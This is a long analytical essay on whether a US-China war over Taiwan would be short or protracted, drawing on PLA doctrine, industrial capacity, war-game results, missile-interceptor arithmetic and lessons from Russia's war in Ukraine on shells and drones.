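If a bomb must land within 10 meters of a bunker to count as a hit, its chance of hitting is 94 percent with satellite signals and 7 percent without them. The attacker therefore needs about one bomb per hit with the signals and about 13 without them. The loss would rarely be this complete, because newer receivers resist jamming and laser-guided weapons need no satellites.

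Cyberattacks would mostly delay the United States. The Department of Defense expects that China could disrupt infrastructure such as a gas pipeline for days to weeks. A two-week delay in loading ships might decide whether Taiwan held out against the kind of quick seizure Dougherty feared, but it would hardly matter in a two-year war.

System destruction warfare also shares a weakness with the "rapid decisive operations" that the Pentagon tested in the Millennium Challenge exercise. Both depend on mapping the enemy correctly. American units that lost their satellites would look for other ways to keep fighting, as Red did when Blue attacked its communications. PLA planners may be as overconfident about American networks as Blue was about Red's.

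### Ships, drones and factories

China announced a defense budget of $231 billion for 2024, but the Department of Defense estimates that the true total was between $304 billion and $377 billion. This is still far below American spending, but China appears to spend a larger share of its budget on equipment. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on buying equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. China doesn't publish its equipment spending, so the small gap could easily be an error in the estimate.

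The Chinese navy is the largest in the world by number of ships. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China put it at more than 370 ships and submarines, when the U.S. Navy had fewer than 300. American ships are larger on average, and the United States has 11 big carriers to China's three, though China wants nine by 2035.

The gap in shipyards is much wider. A 2025 CSIS study found that Chinese yards built more than half of the world's commercial shipping by tonnage in 2024, while American yards built about 0.1 percent. In a long war, China could repair and replace ships much faster than the United States if its yards survived. But its big yards cannot be moved or hidden, and they are on the coast, where American bombers and submarines could fire missiles at them.

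Chinese companies also dominate small drones. By common estimates, DJI alone has about 70 percent of the world market for civilian drones. Other Chinese factories supply many of the motors, batteries and cameras that drone makers elsewhere use, including some parts that American drone programs are trying to do without. A factory that makes camera drones can make cheap reconnaissance or attack drones with fairly small changes. But the Department of Defense was not impressed by the artificial intelligence in the long-range military drones that Chinese companies exhibited in 2024. Most still needed people to fly them or to program fixed targets beforehand.

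China has also been expanding its missile factories. CNN's *‘A new arms race’* (2025) estimated from satellite images that sites linked to missile production had added more than 21 million square feet of floor space since early 2020. The analysis found signs of growth at more than 60 percent of 136 sites belonging to missile makers or the PLA's missile force, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Satellite images, maps and records reveal huge surge in China’s missile production*. The added floor space shows that China intends to build more missiles, but not how many it makes each month or whether they work. Corruption has left China with faulty lids on some missile silos, and investigators have pursued at least 26 current and former managers at state arms companies.

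### Short and long wars in Chinese doctrine

The PLA's doctrine also favors short wars. If the PLA cannot avoid a war, it is supposed to seize the initiative, control escalation, and "minimize the cost and duration of conflict", as the Department of Defense puts it. Chinese writers call this "war control". The local wars described in the 1993 guidelines were also ones that China could keep limited and end on its own terms.

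*The 2024 Carlisle Conference on the PLA* (Arostegui 2026) collects papers on a long war with China for the U.S. Army War College. One contributor, Jerad Harper, observes that until recently both the American and Chinese militaries focused their planning on a "short, sharp war". Harper counts a war as protracted after 30 to 45 days and puts the start of its late phase at six months. The 43-day Gulf War of 1991 falls within that 30-to-45-day threshold, so Chinese and American officers who say they are preparing for a long war may have very different wars in mind.

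China also has a theory of long war, which Mao Zedong set out in *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures from 1938. Mao argued that neither China nor Japan could win quickly. China would first retreat and wear the Japanese down, then hold them in a stalemate while its strength grew, and finally counterattack. Within this long war, Mao wanted fast, decisive battles against isolated enemy units, so a Chinese officer can believe in both quick campaigns and long wars without contradiction.

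Dennis Blasko, another contributor to the volume, compares Mao's theory with China's actual wars and finds that several became protracted, including Korea and the conflict with Vietnam. Others list the Vietnam conflict as a short war because the 1979 invasion was over in a month, but fighting on the border went on for about a decade. According to Daniel Rice's chapter, modern Chinese authors apply Mao's idea well beyond the battlefield.

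Mao's theory is harder to apply to Taiwan. Mao wrote it for a large, weak country that could give up territory to an invader and wait. In a war over Taiwan, China would be the invader, and the defenders and their allies would hope to gain from delay. Roderick Lee's chapter nonetheless imagines how a long war might follow Mao's three stages, with a landing on Taiwan, then a stalemate that spreads into the Pacific and Indian Oceans, and finally a Chinese offensive toward Guam. Lee, an American analyst, devised this scenario to test the PLA's chain of command, and he expects the regional commands to get in one another's way as the war spreads.

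PLA authors have studied the sanctions on Russia since 2022, and some now expect a war with the United States to become a "national total war". The phrase means mobilizing the whole economy and society, but probably not seeking total victory. The Department of Defense thinks the PLA would still want to limit its aims so that it could control the war.

It is unclear what China would do if a quick campaign failed. Its leaders describe Taiwan as a core interest on which they will not compromise, so they might switch to a blockade instead of making peace if they lost a landing fleet. The department expects a blockade to last weeks or months even if China chose it from the start. In 1979, however, Chinese leaders declared that they had taught Vietnam a lesson and withdrew after heavy losses. They might do something similar if continuing the war threatened their hold on power. This uncertainty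 is a good reason for American planners not to rely on a short war, even if Beijing also wants one.

### Chinese weaknesses and American strengths

The PLA has fought no major war since 1979, and none with its present weapons or organization. American forces have far more combat experience, though no serving American officer has fought a navy like China's. Jones and colleagues also doubt that the PLA's army, navy, air force and missile units would work together well in a major war. Each unit has both a commander and a political commissar, who might disagree when a quick decision is needed.

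Purges have made this worse, at least for now. The Department of Defense found that eight of the 42 military officers who joined the Communist Party's Central Committee in October 2022 had since lost their positions or come under investigation. One of the eight headed the office that recommended senior officers for promotion. The replacements may be more honest or just more loyal. The main theme of *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) is that China keeps advancing despite the upheaval.

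Supplies would be a problem for China in a long war. According to the Army War College volume, the PLA had improved its supply services but still had trouble with medical care and equipment maintenance. China also depends on imported oil, most of which comes by sea. In 2025 it was importing about 11 million barrels a day and had more than a billion barrels in storage, enough to replace those imports for about three months. Rationing and pipelines from Russia and Central Asia would make these stocks last considerably longer. The U.S. Navy could stop tankers in the Indian Ocean, beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles, but a blockade there would work too slowly to do much to save Taiwan in the first month.

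An invasion of Taiwan would be one of the most difficult operations the PLA could attempt. The PLA would have to control the air and sea, carry an army across a strait at least 130 kilometers wide, and keep it supplied under fire. The Department of Defense says that China almost certainly lacks enough military ships and aircraft for a large assault and sees no sign that it is building many more landing ships. The PLA practices with civilian ferries instead. These can carry a lot of vehicles, but they are easy to sink and most need a port to unload.

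The United States still leads in operations far from home, with more overseas bases, tankers and transport aircraft. It has several thousand more nuclear warheads than China, and Korda notes that this would still be true if China reached 1,000 by 2030. China was behind in the most advanced AI chips through 2024. But close to its own coast, China has more missiles and ships and is better able to repair them.

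The clearest American lead near Taiwan is in undersea warfare. Jones and colleagues call submarine and antisubmarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", though the navy is working to improve. The United States has about 50 nuclear-powered attack submarines, which can approach the invasion route without needing access to airfields in Japan. The strait is shallow, which makes it awkward for large submarines, but the surrounding waters are deeper.

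Submarines also run out of weapons. If ten of them each carried 24 torpedoes and used two on each ship, they could sink 120 ships at best. They would then have to return to port to reload, and the nearest American submarine base is on Guam, within range of the DF-26.

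## War games and the dispute over how long a war over Taiwan would last

### One war instead of two

By 2018 the Pentagon had concluded that a war with China or Russia would require most of its forces. That year's National Defense Strategy dropped the two-war standard, which had lasted in various forms since 1993. It instead required American forces to be able to defeat one major power while "deterring opportunistic aggression elsewhere".

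Brands and Montgomery (2020), in *One War Is Not Enough*, consider the move to a one-war standard the biggest change in American defense planning since the Cold War ended, though the two-war standard had been weakening for years. In the early 2000s, the United States planned to defeat an aggressor in one region while overthrowing a government in another. By 2012 it planned only to impose "unacceptable costs" on the second enemy. Brands and Montgomery also see a bureaucratic purpose in the change. Several defense secretaries had known that great-power rivalry was returning, but much of the department kept buying equipment to fight weaker enemies. Planning for a single, very demanding war might force it to stop.

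The new standard made a short war more attractive. Its supporters argued that the United States could avoid a second war by winning the first one quickly, because other rivals would see the result and stay out. If one of them attacked anyway, American forces could finish the first war and then turn to the second. Both arguments depend on how long the first war lasts. A leader in Moscow or Tehran would have little time to exploit a six-week war but far more to exploit a two-year one, after which the United States would have to recover whatever its allies had lost. Brands and Montgomery add that even a victorious force would have lost skilled people and complex machines that it could not replace quickly.

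The current strategy still plans for American forces to fight one war and leaves a second to allies. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* calls this "one war plus burden shifting". Under the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, European countries will take primary responsibility for defending themselves against Russia. American forces will concentrate on their own hemisphere and on a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Denial means stopping China from seizing territory, instead of retaking it later. The document does not name Taiwan, but secret guidance from March 2025 reportedly made a quick Chinese seizure of the island the department's "sole pacing scenario", the one it uses to measure its forces.

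The strategy also praises the 2025 bombing of the Houthis in Yemen as a "short, sharp, and decisive campaign". According to a critique from the Stimson Center, the strategy overstates what such air operations achieved. An essay from the Reagan Foundation supports having allies do more but expresses doubt that they can be ready in time.

Five weeks after the strategy came out, the United States was at war with Iran. China did not attack, so in that sense the one-war standard held. But the Iran war used missiles that American forces would need against China, and replacing them takes years. The standard counts only simultaneous wars, so it does not account for how one war can reduce the stock available for a later one.

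### The game the Joint Chiefs lost

In October 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff used a secret war game to test the Joint Warfighting Concept, a new plan for how the services would fight together. General John Hyten, the vice chairman, said in July 2021 that it had "failed miserably". Defense One's *'It Failed Miserably'* (2021) reports that one of the scenarios was a battle for Taiwan. The team playing the enemy had studied American methods for 20 years and, in Hyten's words, "ran rings around us".

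Hyten said the American side gathered its ships and aircraft so that they could protect one another and combine their fire, which made them easy to find and hit with long-range missiles. It also lost its networks almost immediately, though the plan had assumed that information would be available everywhere, as it had been in the 1991 Gulf War and since. Defense News (2021) reported that Hyten told industry executives the first version had not worked out how forces could combine to attack and still spread out to survive.

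The Joint Chiefs then drew up a revised concept, "Expanded Maneuver". Ships, aircraft and ground launchers would stay far apart but fire at the same target at the same time, under one commander. Hyten called this "unbelievably difficult to do". Dispersing forces also makes the second failure more dangerous. Ships that can coordinate by short-range radio or even signal lamps when sailing together need a long-distance network when scattered across a thousand kilometers. Hyten wanted that network to be always on and impossible to hack, but Chinese forces have spent years preparing to break it.

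Some analysts thought the defeat meant little, because American teams often lose war games. CNAS's *Confronting Chaos* (2021) disagreed, because the Pentagon had been developing the concept for years and treated it as a top priority. That seems right. The game was meant to test the concept, and the Joint Chiefs rewrote the concept after losing. That was a better response than scripting the enemy's moves, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge had done. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot judge how badly the Americans lost or whether a slightly different plan would have won.

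### The invasion games

Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. CSIS published the results in January 2023 as *The First Battle of the Next War*. The invasion was set in 2026. Each turn represented three and a half days, and a typical run covered three or four weeks of fighting. The players decided where to send their forces, and rules based on weapons data and past battles determined the losses. The designers started with the conditions they thought most likely and then changed some of them, such as how much help Japan gave.

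In most runs China landed troops but could not keep them supplied, and Taiwan remained self-governing. Taiwan lost when it fought alone. Every side suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft, most of them destroyed on the ground. China lost well over a hundred ships.

In the game, the United States also used up its best weapon for sinking ships, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), within a week. It had about 450 of these missiles, which let a bomber attack a fleet from beyond the reach of most of the fleet's air defenses. In three weeks it typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles, including about 4,000 JASSMs. The designers usually assumed that JASSMs, built to hit targets on land, could also hit ships. When they assumed JASSMs could not, the shortage of LRASMs did more harm.

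Seth Jones, in CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, puts the price of an LRASM at roughly $3 million. At that price, all 450 would cost about $1.35 billion, less than a third as much as one new attack submarine. This suggests that the United States could have afforded more than a week's supply of LRASMs. It does not mean that submarines are a bad purchase, since they did great damage to the Chinese fleet in the same games.

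Taiwan also used up its antiship missiles in about a week. In another game, held for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, American and Taiwanese forces ran low on critical munitions within days, according to the Reagan Foundation.

The invasion series is weaker evidence about how long a war would last, because it shows only who held Taiwan after a month. At that point China still had its factories and shipyards, and its leaders still had to choose between making peace and invading again.

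### Blockades and longer wars

A blockade might go on for months without an outcome as clear as a failed landing. CSIS ran 26 blockade games for *Lights Out?* (2025). Energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. If no ships got through, the island would run out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in twenty. Convoys could bring in more fuel, but they lost many ships, and the players on each side had to decide how much force to use. Taiwan's ability to hold out therefore depended at least as much on fuel storage and merchant crews as on missiles.

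In a game that CNAS ran with NBC News in 2022, neither side won quickly, and the Chinese team set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later ran 15 games about nuclear escalation over Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest on Chinese teams whose invasion was about to fail. The defeat of an invasion, which counted as an American success in the 2023 series, could therefore be the most dangerous moment in the war.

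The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) uses a different kind of exercise, in which participants choose what to buy and build for a great-power war instead of fighting it turn by turn. CSBA's Tyler Hacker writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that players choose differently in a long war than in a short one, for example by expanding factories instead of relying on existing stocks. Analysts can use these exercises to compare preparations for a long war, but the exercises start from the assumption that there will be one.

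### What a war game can establish

A single war game can reveal a problem that planners had missed. The Joint Chiefs learned from one game in which they lost their networks that their concept included no good way to deal with that loss. Repeated games can also show which assumptions matter. If Taiwan's survival consistently depends on whether American aircraft can use Japanese bases, planners learn how important Japan is, even if the games get many details wrong.

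The share of war games a side wins is not its chance of winning a real war, because the designers choose how many games use favorable conditions. If the Americans win 20 of 24 games, they do not necessarily have an 83 percent chance of winning a war. If the designers had played the pessimistic version ten more times, the percentage would have fallen even though the real military balance was the same.

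The games' predictions of missile shortages are more reliable than their predictions of victory. The shortages recur in games with different outcomes, and they follow from having only a few hundred missiles to use against a large invasion fleet. Even so, the games may exaggerate how fast missiles would run out, because players who know that a game will end after four weeks have little reason to save any, while a real commander would have to think about the following year.

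War games are worst at predicting when one side would give up. An officer who loses two carriers in a game faces none of the pressures a president would face after losing them in a war, including thousands of dead sailors, a falling stock market and perhaps a nuclear threat. No set of rules can predict what the president would do, and the length of the war may depend on that decision.

### How many interceptors

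Fein (2026), in *Theater Missile Defense Inventory*, did without players and simply counted missiles. His model for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, asks how many interceptors the United States would need if it had to stop every missile China owns:

$$\text{interceptors needed}=1.3\times\text{Chinese missiles}\times\text{interceptors fired at each}$$

The factor of 1.3 allows for mistakes and imperfect information. Fein assumes about three interceptors for each ballistic missile, roughly the rate in the first four days of the Iran war, and fewer for most cruise missiles, because cheaper weapons would shoot many of those down. The estimates of air- and ship-launched cruise missiles in the table below are Fein's. The other figures are a reconstruction from the Pentagon's missile counts, and they reproduce his totals exactly.

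| Chinese missiles | Number | Patriots needed | THAADs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 900 | 2,700 (3 each) | 0 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,300 | 1,300 (1 each) | 2,600 (2 each) |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 550 | 0 | 1,650 (3 each) |
| Ground-launched cruise | 400 | 400 (1 each) | 0 |
| Subsonic cruise, from aircraft and ships | 9,000 | 4,500 (0.5 each) | 0 |
| Supersonic cruise, from aircraft | 2,000 | 6,000 (3 each) | 0 |
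| Total | 14,150 | 14,900 | 4,250 |
| Total × 1.3 | | 19,370 | 5,525 |

In March 2026 the United States had about 1,500 of the newest Patriot interceptors and 200 THAAD interceptors. If it fired three THAADs at each incoming missile, China could exhaust the supply by firing 67 of its 550 intermediate-range missiles. At current production rates, filling the gap would take 29 years for Patriot and 55 for THAAD.

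The Patriot figure is much less certain than it looks. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments knows how many cruise missiles Chinese aircraft and ships carry, so Fein estimated 11,000 from American purchases of similar weapons. Those missiles account for 70 percent of the Patriot requirement, so the requirement depends largely on the assumption that China buys cruise missiles on an American scale. Fein rates these estimates as low-confidence, but when he halves them, the requirement is still 12,545, more than eight times the stock.

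Fein also calculates a minimum under more favorable conditions. Firing fewer interceptors at each missile reduces the THAAD requirement from 5,525 to 3,120. If half the Chinese missiles never arrive, because of American attacks, breakdowns and Chinese decisions to hold some back, it falls to 1,560. Help from Navy ships lowers it to 1,394, which is seven times the current stock. The same steps reduce the Patriot requirement to 7,082. But firing fewer interceptors lets more missiles through, ships guarding an airfield cannot go on the attack, and bombing launchers on the Chinese mainland could widen the war.

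Bombing the launchers helps most, but it takes time, and interceptors have to protect the bombers' bases until it works. The United States therefore cannot rely on bombing alone to make up for its shortage of interceptors.

Fein's numbers are best read as an upper limit and a demanding minimum, not as a list of what to buy. A base can survive some hits if its aircraft are in concrete shelters or scattered among many airfields, and empty runways do not need defending. The numbers do not depend on how long the war lasts, although Fein presents them as the needs of a protracted war. The model gives the same requirement whether China fires all its missiles in two weeks or in two years. A longer war would raise the requirement because Chinese factories would keep making missiles, but the model leaves out new production.

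### Why the war might be long

The case for expecting a long war rests on four claims: the United States and China are too big to collapse quickly, neither can easily strike a final blow, nuclear weapons rule out total victory, and neither government could readily accept defeat. Krepinevich's *Protracted Great-Power War* (2020) examines versions of all four. He counts a war as protracted after 18 months, the point at which he thinks it seriously strains morale, industry and finances.

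A country's size clearly affects how long it can fight. Germany destroyed enormous Soviet armies in 1941 but could not finish the war, because the Soviet Union could retreat and had moved much of its industry east. China and the United States both have that kind of depth, but Taiwan is a small island that imports nearly all its fuel. If its government surrendered in the third week, the United States would have to decide whether to start a new and harder campaign to retake the island. A country that is able to fight on may also decide not to, as the United States did in Vietnam, where it could have stayed for another decade.

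The claim that neither side could land a final blow was stronger in earlier centuries. Krepinevich cites the Napoleonic Wars, in which Britain ruled the sea and France ruled the land, so neither could reach the other. Today China and the United States can hit each other's factories with missiles. Each would hold back mainly for fear of retaliation, so this claim is essentially the same as the one about nuclear weapons.

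Krepinevich argues that two nuclear powers can fight a long war only if both limit the violence. Neither could demand unconditional surrender or try to overthrow the other's government, so the war would have to end in negotiation. His argument is convincing about how the war would end, but less so about when. Fear of escalation might push both governments to settle in the second week, or it might prolong the war. Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, cites the political scientist Joshua Rovner's warning that "efforts to avoid nuclear catastrophe" could make a long, grinding war more likely. If Chinese leaders felt sure that nobody would use nuclear weapons, they might accept heavy losses in a conventional war.

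The claim about accepting defeat is the strongest on the Chinese side. Greitens notes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has tied Taiwan to the "national rejuvenation" he has promised by 2049, so a failed invasion could endanger the regime. A leader in that position may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose Xi expects to fall from power if he admits defeat, and believes that another year of war has a one in five chance of saving him. He personally has little to lose by fighting on, even if it might ruin China. But a government that controls the news could declare success and withdraw, as China did in Vietnam in 1979.

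The claim is weaker on the American side. In polls that Greitens cites, 74 percent of Americans would support airlifting supplies to Taiwan, but only 36 percent would send troops to defend it. An attack on American bases could quickly change those numbers, and so could the first casualties, perhaps in the other direction. Krepinevich points out that heavy early losses often prolong wars, as they did in the First World War, because governments want a victory big enough to justify them. In Somalia in 1993, the death of 18 American soldiers in one battle instead led the United States to withdraw within six months, but it had much less at stake there.

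Greitens argues mainly that a long war could take several forms, and that planners tend to prepare for only one. Fighting might begin over the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands or a Philippine outpost in the South China Sea. A failed landing on Taiwan might turn into a blockade, and the blockade into something else. Much also depends on Japan. If China attacked American bases there, it would remove aircraft that could sink its invasion fleet, but it would probably bring Japan into the war. Sparing the bases might keep Japan's own forces out of combat, but the American aircraft could still fly if Tokyo agreed. Antiship missiles would be invaluable against a landing but much less useful in a blockade, when Taiwan would need escorts, tankers and stored fuel.

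The best argument that a war would be short is that the fight for Taiwan itself could be decided quickly. If China took the island before American forces arrived, as Dougherty feared, the president might decide that it was too late to fight. A quick defense could also end the war. Elbridge Colby, the principal author of both the 2018 and 2026 strategies according to the United States Studies Centre, argued in *The Strategy of Denial* (2021) that the defenders should defeat the invasion and then keep their aims modest. China would have to choose between accepting a limited defeat and escalating at great risk, and Colby thought it could rationally accept the defeat.

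That might work, but it depends on Chinese leaders calculating calmly at the point where, in the nuclear games, they were under the most pressure. Colby himself has said, in a line Krepinevich quotes, that wars drag on because both sides believe that "fighting on is better than ending it, and they both can". In a war over Taiwan, both sides could fight on, at least for a while. It is much harder to predict whether both would want to, so a long war is a serious possibility but far from certain.

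### How preparing for the first battle can hurt

In *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War*, Montgomery and Ouellet (2024) argue that more missiles and bigger factories, which most people who worry about a long war want, address only half of the problem. They think the Pentagon still plans to rush its forces to the Taiwan Strait and destroy the Chinese fleet, and has merely begun to buy extra supplies in case that takes longer than expected. A government that expected a long war from the start might fight the first month quite differently.

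To fight a long war, the United States must first survive the opening. Suppose it has 100 warships. If it sends 80 to Taiwan at once and loses half of them, it has 60 left. If it sends 40 and loses half, it has 80 left. At a building rate of five ships a year, making up that difference would take four years. Montgomery and Ouellet would therefore look for ways to keep China from establishing itself on Taiwan that put fewer American forces at risk. They might hold back many forces at first so that these could fight later, at a time and place the United States chose. They point out that American planners did something similar before the Second World War, when they gave up on rushing across the Pacific to defend American possessions and planned to wear Japan down gradually.

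A smaller force may, however, lose the first battle. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with half as many ships has only a quarter of the strength, so the 40 ships might lose more than half their number and achieve very little. The precedent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the Philippines fell in 1942 and American forces did not return until late 1944, after an industrial effort that China would now be better placed to make. Hacker notes in the Modern War Institute article that Roosevelt had begun a limited mobilization two years before Pearl Harbor, yet American forces remained poorly equipped for war on that scale until 1943.

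Some forces largely avoid this dilemma. Submarines, and bombers based in Australia or Alaska, could attack an invasion fleet without operating from airfields within easy reach of Chinese missiles. They would be useful in the first week and might survive into the second year. But the bombers depend on the long-range missiles that the United States used up in a week in the CSIS games.

Montgomery and Ouellet also think that the United States would have to damage China's economy and industry to win a long war, because China could rebuild a lost fleet. But the war would stay limited only as long as both sides avoided attacks that seemed meant to destroy the other's power, and bombing shipyards and factories might seem like such an attack. Stopping Chinese trade at sea would be safer but slower.

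They explain persuasively why planners prefer short wars anyway. The Pentagon uses its scenarios to restrain budgets as well as to make strategy, and a short war is cheaper to prepare for. It is also easier to analyze, because planners can estimate how many aircraft will reach Guam by the tenth day but have no good way to estimate how determined Chinese leaders will be after ten months.

### Do missile stocks deter China?

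Jones doubts that "empty bins" will deter China. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) disagrees, though it accepts that the shortages are serious. It argues that no leader would start a war with a nuclear superpower because its missile stocks were low. Xi would also have to consider his purged officer corps, the extreme difficulty of a landing, the damage to China's economy, and whether he might still get Taiwan without fighting. Firing Tomahawks at Iran did not make any of these more favorable to him. The war may even have shown that President Trump was willing to use force despite opposition at home.

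Brookings also examines earlier cases of opportunism. Japan moved into Southeast Asia after Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands, and Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 while Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine. In both cases the opportunity arose because a long war had drained the protecting power's strength or defeated it, which a few weeks of bombing Iran did not do to the United States.

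This is a good argument that the shortage alone is unlikely to cause a war. It is less reassuring about a leader who already wants to attack for other reasons and is deciding whether to do so now. Brookings counts antiship missiles among the weapons that the Iran war left largely untouched, but the stock could still be too small for a war over Taiwan, since these missiles ran out after a week in the CSIS games.

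Missile stocks may also influence what kind of war Chinese leaders expect. Krepinevich thinks the best way to prevent a long war is to convince a rival that the United States would win one, and Greitens makes a similar point about a China that hopes to win quickly. If Beijing believes that American forces will have little left to fire after the first month, it may conclude that it only needs to hold out that long. Larger stocks and working production lines would make that strategy less likely to work. But missiles ordered today will take years to arrive, so until then the United States will have to rely mostly on Xi's other reasons to hesitate.

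## Russia's war in Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia tried to defeat Ukraine before anyone else could intervene, which is roughly what American planners fear China may do to Taiwan. Russia is the only near-peer rival that has tested a short-war plan against a large modern army since the Cold War. It expected the invasion to take ten days. More than four years and nine months later, on December 4, 2026, American, European and Ukrainian officials were still preparing for peace talks with Moscow (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). The war has lasted more than three times Krepinevich's 18-month threshold for a protracted war.

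### The ten-day plan

Ukrainian troops captured copies of the Russian orders. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) used these and Ukrainian military data to reconstruct the Russian plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general who took part in wartime decisions, so the report is partly a participant's account.

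Russia planned to begin by bombing air defenses, airfields, headquarters and ammunition depots. Its troops would drive on Kyiv along both banks of the Dnipro River while others cut off about half of the Ukrainian army in the Donbas, in the east. Special units would kill or capture Ukraine's leaders. By the tenth day the Russian army would be clearing up what one captured document called "individual scattered units", and Russia would annex the country by August. The planners spared power stations and railways because they expected to need them for the occupation.

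Russia's plan assumed that speed would make foreign help irrelevant, that pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up once the country's leaders were gone, that control of heating, electricity and money would keep everybody else quiet, and that the Russian army would beat the Ukrainian one. The first three assumptions were guesses about how people would behave rather than about military strength, and the Russian security service based some of them on surveys showing that Ukrainians distrusted their politicians.

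Zabrodskyi and colleagues think Russia's plan could have worked if it had been carried out competently. Russian deception drew Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv, which gave the attackers a twelve-to-one advantage north of the city. In the south, Russia captured a lot of territory by moving quickly, even though the inhabitants did not want it there. Russia's opening strikes hit 75 percent of fixed defense sites within 48 hours, but Ukraine had already moved many of its aircraft, mobile air defenses and munitions.

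The secrecy that fooled the Ukrainians also hurt the Russians, because many units got their orders only hours before crossing the border. They then drove down the roads in columns with instructions to bypass resistance. Russian planners had assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, though eight years of fighting in the Donbas had left it with a large pool of veterans. The massed fire of two artillery brigades did more to stop the advance on Kyiv than the anti-tank missiles that got most of the publicity. The Russians gave up on the capital after about five weeks.

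CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* blames poor planning, supply problems and low readiness. The plan also had a flaw that a better army could share, so the failure is not only a lesson about Russia, and a better army might not win in ten days either. The plan contained no alternative course of action and no point at which commanders would check whether it was working. Apparently nobody had the job of arguing against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, by contrast, lost a war game and so had a warning before they had to fight a war.

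### Shells

Russia could survive the failure of its plan because the Soviet Union had prepared for a much longer war and left behind thousands of tanks and guns and millions of shells. This complicates the argument that unused stocks are a waste. Refurbished tanks and ordinary shells often still work after decades, although a guided missile from the 1980s may be useless by now.

At the start of the war, Russia had 2,433 artillery guns to Ukraine's 1,176, and 3,547 rocket launchers to Ukraine's 1,680. For about six weeks the two sides fired roughly equal amounts of ammunition. Ukraine then began to run out, and by June Russia was firing ten times as much.

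Western ammunition and rockets helped Ukraine recover. In autumn 2022 it retook most of Kharkiv province and the city of Kherson. Russia called up 300,000 reservists and dug in. Ukraine's big offensive in the summer of 2023 stalled in deep minefields. Since then neither side has broken through, and the war has depended on how fast each can replace its losses.

The table below gives artillery use and production as daily rates. The Russian rates of fire come from Ukrainian military data reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's war is getting cheaper*. The Ukrainian rate and the first two American figures come from Barno and Bensahel's *America is Not Prepared for a Protracted War* (2024). The third American figure comes from Army officials, and the Russian production figure is a NATO intelligence estimate.

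| | Shells per day |
|---|---|
| Russian fire, autumn 2022 | 40,000–60,000 |
| Russian fire, spring 2025 | 23,000 |
| Ukrainian fire, highest rate early in the war | 8,000 |
| Russian production, early 2024 | about 8,200 |
| American production, before the invasion | about 470 |
| American production expected soon, as of December 2024 | 2,300–2,700 |
| American production, mid-2025 | about 1,300 |

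At its highest rate of fire, Ukraine would have used a month of prewar American shell production in less than two days. The United States spent several billion dollars expanding production but fell short of its targets. The European Union aimed to have the capacity to make 2 million shells a year, or about 5,500 a day, by the end of 2025.

Russia could not keep up its early rate of fire either. If it fired 50,000 shells a day and made 8,200, its stocks would shrink by about 1.25 million a month. North Korea sent millions more shells, but Russian fire still fell by about half. Euromaidan Press credits Ukrainian attacks on guns and depots. Drones had also taken over some of the artillery's work by then, so the decline may not be due only to shortage. The figures for Russia are rough because they come from its enemies and combine shells of different sizes, both new and refurbished.

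### Drones

The most common attack drone is the FPV, or "first-person view", a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using an onboard camera. Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank commander, said in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) that tanks could no longer risk crossing an open field. His own tank stays hidden under netting.

Russian troops now usually attack in small groups, often on foot or on motorcycles, through a zone about 20 kilometers deep in which drones can find and hit almost anything. Massing forces for a breakthrough is less effective than it once was. The attacker's mine-clearing vehicles may be destroyed before they reach the front, and according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, defenders in neighboring sectors can fire at the massed force without moving. An attacker who finds a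 gap can advance through it only at walking pace.

Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones differ partly because they measure different things. Ukraine's General Staff says drones killed or severely wounded 32,739 Russians in September 2026, or 71 percent of that month's total of 46,230 (Rushton 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of 80 percent, up from less than 10 percent early in the war. Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones account for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but not every strike causes casualties.

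Ukraine has video of its drone kills, so they are better documented than most wartime claims. Units also earn points for these kills that they can exchange for more equipment, which gives crews a reason to film every success. Deaths from artillery may go unrecorded. Drones also find targets for the artillery, and the resulting deaths could reasonably be attributed to either weapon. It seems safe to say that drones cause most of the casualties, but it is unclear whether their share is closer to 65 percent or 80 percent.

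Drone production is harder to estimate. Ukrainian officials have said that their country made more than 2 million drones in 2024 and soon afterward had the capacity to make over 4 million a year, but capacity can exceed orders. The number of drones Russia uses gives a rough minimum for its production. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainians faced about 2,330 Russian FPV drones a day in January 2025 and nearly 7,000 a day in February 2026. At the later rate, Russia would need about 2.6 million a year, plus any that crashed or lost their signal before the Ukrainians could count them.

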